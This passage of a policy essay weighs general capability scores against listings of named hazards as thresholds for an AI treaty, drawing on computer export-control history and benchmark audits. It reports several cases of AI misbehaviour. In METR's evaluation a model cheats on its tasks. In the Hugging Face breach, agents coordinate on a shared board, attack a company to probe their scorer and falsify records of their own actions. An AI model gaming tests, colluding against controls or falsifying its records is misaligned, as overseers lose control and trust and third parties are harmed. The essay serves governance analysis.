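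The complaint that countries define terms differently applies mainly to schemes that describe their tiers in words. An ECI of 160 means the same thing whatever governments call the model, and so does a listing for models that can attack a well-defended network without help. But a treaty that prohibited "super intelligence" and left its definition to national law would ban every AI system in the United States and perhaps none elsewhere, so the treaty itself would have to define the term.

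## Which scheme is easier to game?

A treaty threshold gives developers near it a reason to stay below it. Governments have met this problem in export controls on computing. Since at least 1992, the United States has used performance figures to decide which computers, and later which chips, need an export licence. These figures work much like a general capability scale. They measure power regardless of use, because officials cannot tell from a machine whether its buyer will forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion.

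### The computer limits of the 1990s

Officials rated each computer by its composite theoretical performance, an estimate of the most operations it could carry out in a second. The formula combined arithmetic on long and short numbers into one figure, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for machines above a limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, traces how that limit changed. From 1996, the table gives the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

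| Date of change or announcement | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, mainly because ordinary technology kept overtaking it. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times what had counted as high performance in 1992. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, and the government set the new limit at that figure.

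The military value of a given machine did not fall while the export limit rose. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a two-hundredth of the 2002 limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), from the office that audits the government for Congress, criticised the official case for the last increase, which focused on how widely available such computers were.

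Buyers could also get past the limit by linking several computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective because it applied to single machines. While the limit stood at 28,000 MTOPS, people were linking uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000. The control still hindered buyers. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, since operators had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's own software did automatically.

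Defenders of the measure argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none because it gave every manufacturer and official the same standard. A Commerce Department committee examined three alternatives, and GAO found that none of them would solve the problem of clusters.

The government replaced the formula in 2006. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's export-control office, explains that the old measure put cheap mass-market machines on a level with specialised "vector" supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security. The new measure counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers:

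adjusted peak performance = weight × peak 64-bit operations per second

The 2006 formula gave vector machines a weight of 0.9 and others 0.3, and the limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau dropped short-number arithmetic from the formula because it had overstated the scientific ability of some computers by up to a factor of two. That made sense for weapons simulation, but modern AI chips do most of their work on short numbers, so the formula would leave out most of what makes them useful.

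Governments had to raise the new limit as well. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reports an increase agreed at an international meeting in December 2009, and Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* reports another in 2015.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) states that the aim was to limit China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, intelligence and surveillance. A chip needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if it exceeded two thresholds at once.

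One threshold was a processing performance of 4,800. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains this as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The other threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). That rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

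Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, slowed the links but not the processing in two products it made for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. Fierce Sensors' *Biden rules would hurt advanced chip sales to China by Nvidia, others* says Intel did something similar to a lesser extent. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this was legal, and the Bureau came to believe that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

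In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test. A chip for data centres now needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and is a proxy for how advanced the chip is. Export Compliance Daily reports that the Bureau added it to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful. The hypothetical chips below show the effect of the change.

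| Invented data-centre chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Licence for China in 2022? | Licence for China in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 5,000 | 900 | 800 | 6.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Flagship with slower links | 5,000 | 400 | 800 | 6.25 | No | Yes |
| Small modern chip | 1,800 | 400 | 300 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| Large, less advanced chip | 1,800 | 400 | 600 | 3.0 | No | No |

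The new rule covered Nvidia's A800 and H800. Mui's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reports that it also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, although gaming chips faced lighter requirements. CSET's *A Growing Yard* later identified 13 ordinary Intel server processors that might need an expedited licence for China. Their designers had simply been making them better at AI work, so the threshold began to cover products that perhaps nobody had in mind, as the MTOPS limit had. Nvidia produced another chip for China, the H20, which The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* mentions.

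Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing chips to stay under one of its two thresholds. It did this legally and openly, reducing the measured quality that its customers would miss least and leaving the rest intact. The rule made this easy because a chip needed a licence only if it crossed both thresholds. Density is harder to exploit because a designer can lower it only by making a less advanced chip, which is roughly what the government wanted.

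The government's corrected rule took effect on 17 November 2023, 13 months after the first one, and buyers kept the chips that Nvidia had sold them in between. A similar delay in an AI treaty could do more harm, because nobody could recall any weights that developers had published in the meantime.

### Designing models to the line

Under a general capability scale, a developer can improve any ability the scale doesn't measure. A limit on perplexity would not restrict post-training, and Ivanov found that about half of open-weight progress continued at fixed perplexity. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index, includes almost nothing on cyber security, so a company could greatly improve its model's cyber abilities with little effect on the model's score. It might do so for purely commercial reasons.

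A developer could also divide abilities among several models, as computer buyers divided work among machines. Suppose a treaty averages a model's scores in four fields and sets its threshold at 150. A single model that scores 156 in each field would exceed it. The developer could instead train two models, one that scores 160 in software and mathematics and 138 in biology and languages, and another with the reverse profile. Both average 149. If the developer's product sends each question to the better model, customers get the performance of a model that scores 160 in every field.

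The chip rules add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limits by putting several weaker chips side by side. A treaty could likewise require inspectors to test the whole product a customer uses, including every model behind it. This would be only a partial fix, because a user could still combine models from two companies. Hazard-specific listings have the same weakness, since different models could handle different stages of a cyber attack.

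Training on the test raises a model's score, so it would not help a developer trying to stay below a threshold. But it could help wherever a good score brings a benefit, such as permission to pass the next limit after showing that people can still monitor a model. It could also distort the threshold itself. If the parties set the threshold at "as capable as GPT-5", and answers in GPT-5's training data had raised its scores, a later model without that advantage could be more capable than GPT-5 and still rank below it.

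How easily a developer can game a hazard-specific listing depends largely on its wording. OpenAI's High cyber threshold mentions automating whole attacks, so a developer could argue that its model falls below the threshold because a person has to approve one step. The chip rules have a similar weakness in the phrase "designed or marketed" for data centres, which makes officials consider a company's marketing as well as its hardware. The chemical Schedules had the same problem with the agent used on Navalny, which they did not list.

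Developers can also train a model so that it lacks a listed ability. This may not be gaming, because a company that removes dangerous biological abilities to avoid the biological listing has served the treaty's purpose, provided the removal lasts. The unlearning experiments showed that it often doesn't, although filtering the training data works better. A company could therefore, intentionally or not, release an open-weight model that tests below the threshold but that others could then fine-tune to exceed it.

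A single general capability score is probably easier to game, because a developer can stay under the limit while keeping, or even improving, the model's dangerous ability. To stay under a well-written hazard entry, the developer has to give up some of that ability. This advantage depends on testers examining open-weight models after further training. If they test only the released version, the hazard entry could be the weaker scheme, since a few hours of fine-tuning might make the classification wrong but would be less likely to raise a general score much.

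### What happens to test scores under pressure

Commercial pressure already pushes AI benchmark scores up. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and found faults that would have misled a treaty body.

The first benchmark, the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, is one of those Ho and colleagues used for their scale. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults, such as checks that rejected correct solutions or required features the instructions never mentioned.

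About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, up six points in six months. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, including its own, and found that all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem test, about as much as the six-month gain.

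Nobody needs to have cheated for this to happen. The problems came from public software projects whose code many companies use for training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

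These errors run in both directions, so a treaty body could not correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It would need auditors to check the tests continually. The auditors should be independent, since OpenAI was judging benchmarks on which its own models compete.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard software. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

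| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most important long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the usual method gives an awkward result of 11.3 hours, which is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes.

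If a treaty set its threshold at 16 hours, its duties would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring method, but they would under either alternative. The usual method is reasonable for measuring honest work, but in a treaty it would give a lower classification to a model that breaks the rules more often. The parties would have to fix the scoring rule in advance, along with the wording of tasks and prompts, which METR believes affects how often a model cheats.

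METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR understood that this review would cover only confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Export officials already require independent testing for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some sales to China, on conditions that include testing by an independent party in the United States to confirm a chip's performance.

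Models may detect that they are being tested and perform below their real ability, which weakens both a general scale and separate listings by hazard.

### Countermeasures

Secret tests are the obvious response to contaminated benchmarks, because secrecy keeps the answers out of training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, though it acknowledges that these take a lot of resources. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing when a test is broken. They could not have checked OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench if the benchmark's tasks had been secret. A treaty body could reduce this problem by publishing each set of tests after retiring it. States would then learn whether past classifications were sound, but too late to correct them when it mattered.

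A safety margin sets the threshold below the level that the parties fear. Developers can still design models to fall just under the threshold, but those models will be less dangerous. The size of the margin is hard to choose. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts gave a figure about six times as high as counting them as failures. To allow for an error that large, a treaty concerned about models at 16 hours would need a threshold of about two and a half hours. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was already above that, so the treaty would have covered models that few people now consider especially dangerous.

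Falling within the margin could instead trigger an enquiry. Under the 2023 rules, a factory that receives a design for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory has to investigate before making it, though the chip may turn out to need no licence. An AI treaty could require extra testing of any model within, say, a few ECI points of the threshold, and reserve the full duties for models above it.

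Nvidia's response to the 2022 rule showed that using several measures helps only if the rule combines them well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the 2023 rule restricts a chip that exceeds either of two parameters. An AI treaty with the same structure would impose duties on a model once it crossed the threshold on any measure, whether a general score or a hazard test. Model B, strong in everything except biology, would be covered because of its general score, and Model C, the biology specialist, because of its biology test.

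In the earlier example of 1,000 models, at a correlation of 0.9, the general line caught 69 of the 100 most hazardous. Accurate hazard tests would catch the other 31, bringing the number of models with duties to 131. Lowering the general line enough to catch 95 would have put duties on about 240.

The combination also works better than a listing alone if developers game the tests. Suppose they hide half of the 100 hazardous models from the hazard tests, and a model's general score doesn't affect whether they succeed. A listing alone would catch 50. Adding the general line would catch the 69 models above it and about half of the other 31, or roughly 85 in total.

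But each added measure makes the rule harder to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant public comments on its 2022 export controls. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the controls, and that other companies would either break the rules unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The Bureau disagreed with that assessment in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but simplified the calculations.

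A rule that applies when a product crosses any one line will also cover more harmless products, as the gaming card and the server processors show. The Bureau responded with a lighter procedure for chips in the middle of the range. An exporter to China has to apply at least 25 days before shipping, which gives officials time to object. A treaty could treat a model that crosses only one line the same way, requiring notice and closer testing before release instead of banning it. Twenty-five days would probably be too short for that, since METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol remained uncertain even after a full evaluation.

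## Which scheme catches dangers that nobody foresaw?

Hazard tests find only the abilities that somebody thought to test for. On 2 December 2026, three American security bodies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Cryptography keeps bank transfers, passwords and state secrets unreadable to outsiders. The thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for biology, cyber attack and AI research do not mention codebreaking.

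The damage so far seems small. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* (Arab News) reports that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking the mathematical problems behind encryption, which nobody can yet use in practice.

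Governments had worried for years that quantum computers would break encryption, and the United States and Britain aim to replace vulnerable encryption by the start of 2031. So the drafters of a hazard list could have known a great deal about codebreaking and still not have listed it as an AI hazard.

### The argument for a general scale

Supporters of a general scale answer that regulators can cover a model without naming its abilities in advance. OpenAI's Pachocki notes that GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. Both abilities came as models got better at predicting text. He also argues that tests of particular abilities go out of date. Most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and by the time of GPT-4, models had mastered most of the tests used in GPT-2's day. But OpenAI has tracked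 perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, throughout.

Lists of dangers go out of date. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, partly because it feared mass-produced misinformation. A treaty list from that year would probably have included misinformation but not software that writes its own cyber attacks.

OpenAI wrote one of the leading hazard lists, yet it admits that it does not know which abilities will appear next and may not be testing for them. This is strong evidence against relying on a list alone. After the encryption announcement, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities people had not considered, some of them obvious in hindsight, and that anyone who limits AI's future to a list of things is starting from a bad premise.

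The evidence that a scale gives useful warning is weaker. OpenAI matched abilities to perplexity scores after the models existed, and only for its own models. Almost any series of improving scores could be matched to abilities in this way. Pachocki's one forecast is that more new abilities will arrive between 0.68 and 0.70. But nearly every major model does something its predecessors could not, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

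### Do new abilities arrive abruptly?

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities appear this way, tests of today's models cannot predict them.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Researchers had often given no credit for nearly right answers. With a metric that gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. The table shows the effect for an invented task with ten steps, where a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right.

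| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Someone who records only completed tasks sees almost nothing until the model gets about 80% of the steps right, and then sees a leap.

Britain's AI Security Institute has seen something similar on its 32-step simulated attack. The average number of steps models completed rose for two years before any model completed all 32, so counting steps gave a warning that counting only full completions would have missed.

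Schaeffer's side is probably right about the cause of many jumps, so a treaty should score partial progress on every hazard it lists. But only a completed attack harms anyone, so harm can still arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill has grown steadily. Scoring partial progress also requires someone to choose the task and divide it into steps, which nobody does for a danger they have not thought of. Neither side offers a way to identify such an ability in advance.

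A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025), explains why perplexity is easier to predict than test results, based on five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. To predict test results, a forecaster has to predict how much probability a model will give to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

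Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 35%, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the right answer 40%. It will answer correctly if the probability of that wrong answer has fallen to 25%, but not if it has risen to 45%. The paper finds signs that researchers could forecast the probabilities of wrong answers too. That would improve predictions on existing tests, but it would leave out abilities that no test covers.

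### Warning without a diagnosis

When a model crosses a general threshold, inspectors can tell that they should look harder, but they have little idea what to look for or which safeguard will work. The encryption problem, for example, is solved by changing the encryption. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies jointly backed the American government's call to move to newer standards. Restricting a model might allow more time for that work, but it can't fix the websites that use the old methods.

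Some precautions suit almost any danger. Developers can limit access to a new model, protect its weights, monitor its use and tell the people who could fix a weakness before telling the public, as with the companies' confidential disclosures to the security agencies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bases a first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models, a test that is useful whatever abilities the models develop. A treaty could attach duties like these to a general scale. Other precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching a browser, are possible only after someone has identified the hazard.

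How well a scale warns of danger also depends on what it measures. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produced more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since sped up again at OpenAI, so his worry that it would stall now looks dated. His criticism of the laws has held up better, because perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and an alarm based on it would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

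Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own pretraining curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI. He calls the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But, like Pachocki, he notes that it leaves out what models gain after pretraining.

An index of benchmarks has the opposite fault. It registers gains from later training, but a new ability raises it only if that ability also helps with the existing tests. Perplexity can be measured without a theory of which abilities matter, so it is better at detecting surprises from pretraining. The index is better at detecting surprises from later training, but neither is dependable.

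### How the companies' lists have changed

The three leading companies have kept hazard lists since 2023 or 2024, long enough to have a record.

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Listed since December 2023 | Listed since September 2023 | Listed since May 2024 |
| Cyber attack | Listed since December 2023 | Described without a threshold, then dropped in February 2026 | Listed since May 2024 |
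| Persuasion | Listed in December 2023, removed in April 2025 | No threshold | Added in September 2025 as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Within "model autonomy" in 2023, separate entry since April 2025 | Separate entry since October 2024 | Listed since May 2024 |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework when it narrowed the framework to severe, measurable dangers whose harm is either sudden or impossible to undo. It left persuasion to its other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns. Five months later Google DeepMind added an entry for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic thought nobody yet understood the ability well enough to make commitments about it. All three positions are defensible, so a treaty would have difficulty choosing one.

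The cyber record is worse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described automated attacks, including the discovery of new chains of software flaws, but said that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 removed the category. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that this left the question unresolved, and that Anthropic kept testing for cyber ability without committing to act on the results.

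Automated AI research is the best example in favor of separate listings. All three companies identified it early, and OpenAI and Anthropic turned a vague concern about autonomy into a listed hazard with its own threshold.

Researchers had discussed every hazard in the table before a company listed it, so the lists have mostly recorded known worries. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their policies concentrated on fixed categories and had no process for detecting new threats. Some companies also weakened commitments from one version to the next. Outsiders could not easily tell whether such a change was a sensible correction or a lowering of standards without a log of changes and reasons. A treaty could at least require a published reason for every deletion.

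### The Hugging Face breach

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

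METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents then noticed traces of one another in a shared software store, and one of them turned it into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had posted over 70,000 messages and files. A few agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the board passed its work to a successor with more computing power as its own budget ran down.

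On 11 July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concludes they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required data, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some small falsification.

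OpenAI's cyber entry only loosely fits this case. Before the breach, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the Critical threshold, and described it as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. That may have been accurate for one agent, but METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, and OpenAI's threshold is defined by what "the model" can do. The lower threshold, High, mainly triggers safeguards before release, and the breach happened in an internal test.

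Other entries on the list come closer to covering this. Since April 2025 OpenAI has named "undermining safeguards" and long-range autonomy as subjects for research, but it has set no thresholds for them, so no test result could trigger a duty. Google DeepMind has an entry for models that can evade basic oversight so well that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control, and falsifying transcripts is at least a step towards that. None of these entries covers agents organising among themselves, the behaviour that most needed a different kind of test.

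A general score would have done little better. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, measured by METR's usual method, did not stand out, but the amount it cheated in the same evaluation did. The July attack began with cheating, although agents running on other models also took part. The useful sign was in the testers' notes, and inspectors would have missed it under a treaty that gave them only the score.

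One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected the attack, and calls it a major warning shot that may be the last. The right safeguard is not obvious even in hindsight. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A general scale that required isolated testing for its top tier would have imposed a precaution that OpenAI already believed it had taken.

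### Open-ended testing

Testers can work without a checklist by giving a model varied tasks, watching what it does and following up anything odd. This would probably have a better chance of finding a new danger than another benchmark, but it needs many sessions. If a behaviour appears in one session in 1,000, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 sessions and a 95% chance in 3,000. They also need the right conditions, since a test with ten agents might never have produced what happened among tens of thousands.

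Testers can also record a behaviour without noticing it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. It had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The team at least knew what it was looking for, whereas open-ended testers would not.

Testers need time as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before release, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside can verify such pauses and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. Under a treaty, crossing a general threshold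 could trigger a wait, and outside testers could use that time to examine the model. Even a 90-day wait before release would not have prevented the July breach, because it happened during testing, which would continue during the wait.

Real incidents also reveal unforeseen dangers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

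### Adding entries quickly

A standing scientific body could turn such findings into new entries. Speed matters more for AI than it did for chemicals. The first change to the chemical Schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best AI models would gain about 31 points in that time, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

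International drug control has a faster procedure. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, a United Nations commission can tell countries to apply strict controls to a substance provisionally while the World Health Organization is still studying it. A similar rule for AI would let the scientific body list an ability as soon as testers had credible evidence of it. The listing would bind developers at once and lapse after, say, six months unless the parties confirmed it.

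After the Hugging Face breach, the body might have listed agents that cooperate, without permission, to defeat controls. It could have started with a modest duty, such as testing many copies of a model together before using them in large numbers. The parties would have had until January to improve the wording.

The parties would still have to decide who can stop an entry. Russia's objection was enough to send the Novichok proposal to a full conference. If one country could suspend a provisional AI entry, the home country of the model's developer would have a strong incentive to do so. A safer rule would keep the entry in force during the dispute and require a majority to remove it. Deleting an entry should also be harder than adding one, given what happened to Anthropic's cyber category.

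Companies would reasonably worry about a body that lists too much. There is little agreement, for example, on whether persuasion belongs on a list at all, and a provisional entry for it could restrict advertising, teaching and ordinary chatbots. An expiry date would limit how long those restrictions last. Light initial duties would make them less severe, but would also give less protection if the danger turned out to be real.

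### A catch-all clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion would not transfer well to AI, because it depends on a chemical's intended purpose and quantity. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and it consists of the same few files whether its owner is writing advertisements or planning an attack.

An AI clause could instead impose duties based on harm, covering any model, listed or not, whose developer knew or should have known that it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A treaty could borrow the threshold that California and New York already use, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that, so the clause would also need to cover serious unauthorised actions by the AI system itself. The clause would be weak without a duty to test, because a developer that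 never looks for dangers can claim it did not know of any.

European export law relies less on guessing what a company knew. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. An AI agency could similarly notify a developer that one of its models now counts as listed. That would give the developer certainty, but it works only after the agency has learned of the danger.

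A stricter approach would cover everything by default and then make exceptions. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) applies this approach to a different problem, limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield write that the simplest robust definition would count all of a company's work. They then exclude some safety research and product work, but would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up AI.

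If applied to hazards, the default would treat every model above a general threshold as dangerous in all respects until its developer showed otherwise. The developer could pass tests to clear the model of dangers in biology or cyber attack, but it could never prove the absence of an ability that nobody has described. The remaining duties would therefore last as long as the model did. That might be tolerable for monitoring, incident reports and careful testing, but it would make a ban permanent.

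## How do existing laws and treaty drafts combine the two?

Most existing rules for advanced AI combine a general measure with a list of hazards, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines its Schedules with a tonnage rule for plants that make unlisted chemicals. Lawmakers usually start with a training-compute threshold, which a regulator can apply with little effort, and then name the dangers that developers have to manage. The rules differ mainly in how much depends on the threshold. In Europe it creates a presumption, which a developer can contest. In California it helps determine which companies the law covers, and in one treaty draft it determines which training is legal.

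### The European presumption

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a general capability scale whose threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model. The Act doesn't specify a score on this scale. Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

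A developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, explains that the company must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk. Compute therefore determines which developers must produce evidence, and the outcome depends on evidence about capability. Treaty negotiators might accept a crude compute figure more easily if the developer of an unusual model could still argue for an exception. But a company that benefits from a low test result has little reason to test its model thoroughly.

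The fixed figure also matches the moving definition less well over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, well below the European threshold. The 2023 model would still be above the threshold, although it is now far behind the leading models. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and can add benchmarks to it.

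The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, training compute, benchmark results, level of autonomy and access to tools, as well as how many people and businesses use it. Two identical models could therefore be classified differently because one has more users, which makes the European test closer to a measure of added harm than to a ranking by ability.

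It is unclear whether the Commission could designate Model C, the small biology specialist. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and, as with ESM3, a model that works only in biology may not be general enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that produces only protein or DNA sequences does not meet the second condition.

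The guidelines are firmer about models derived from larger ones. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a smaller or more efficient version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, so a developer cannot escape the basic rules by shrinking a large model before selling it.

### Named risks in the Code of Practice

The Act's compute rule does not say which dangers a developer should look for. The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces its full text. Companies that sign must always assess four risks from their most advanced models:

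- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
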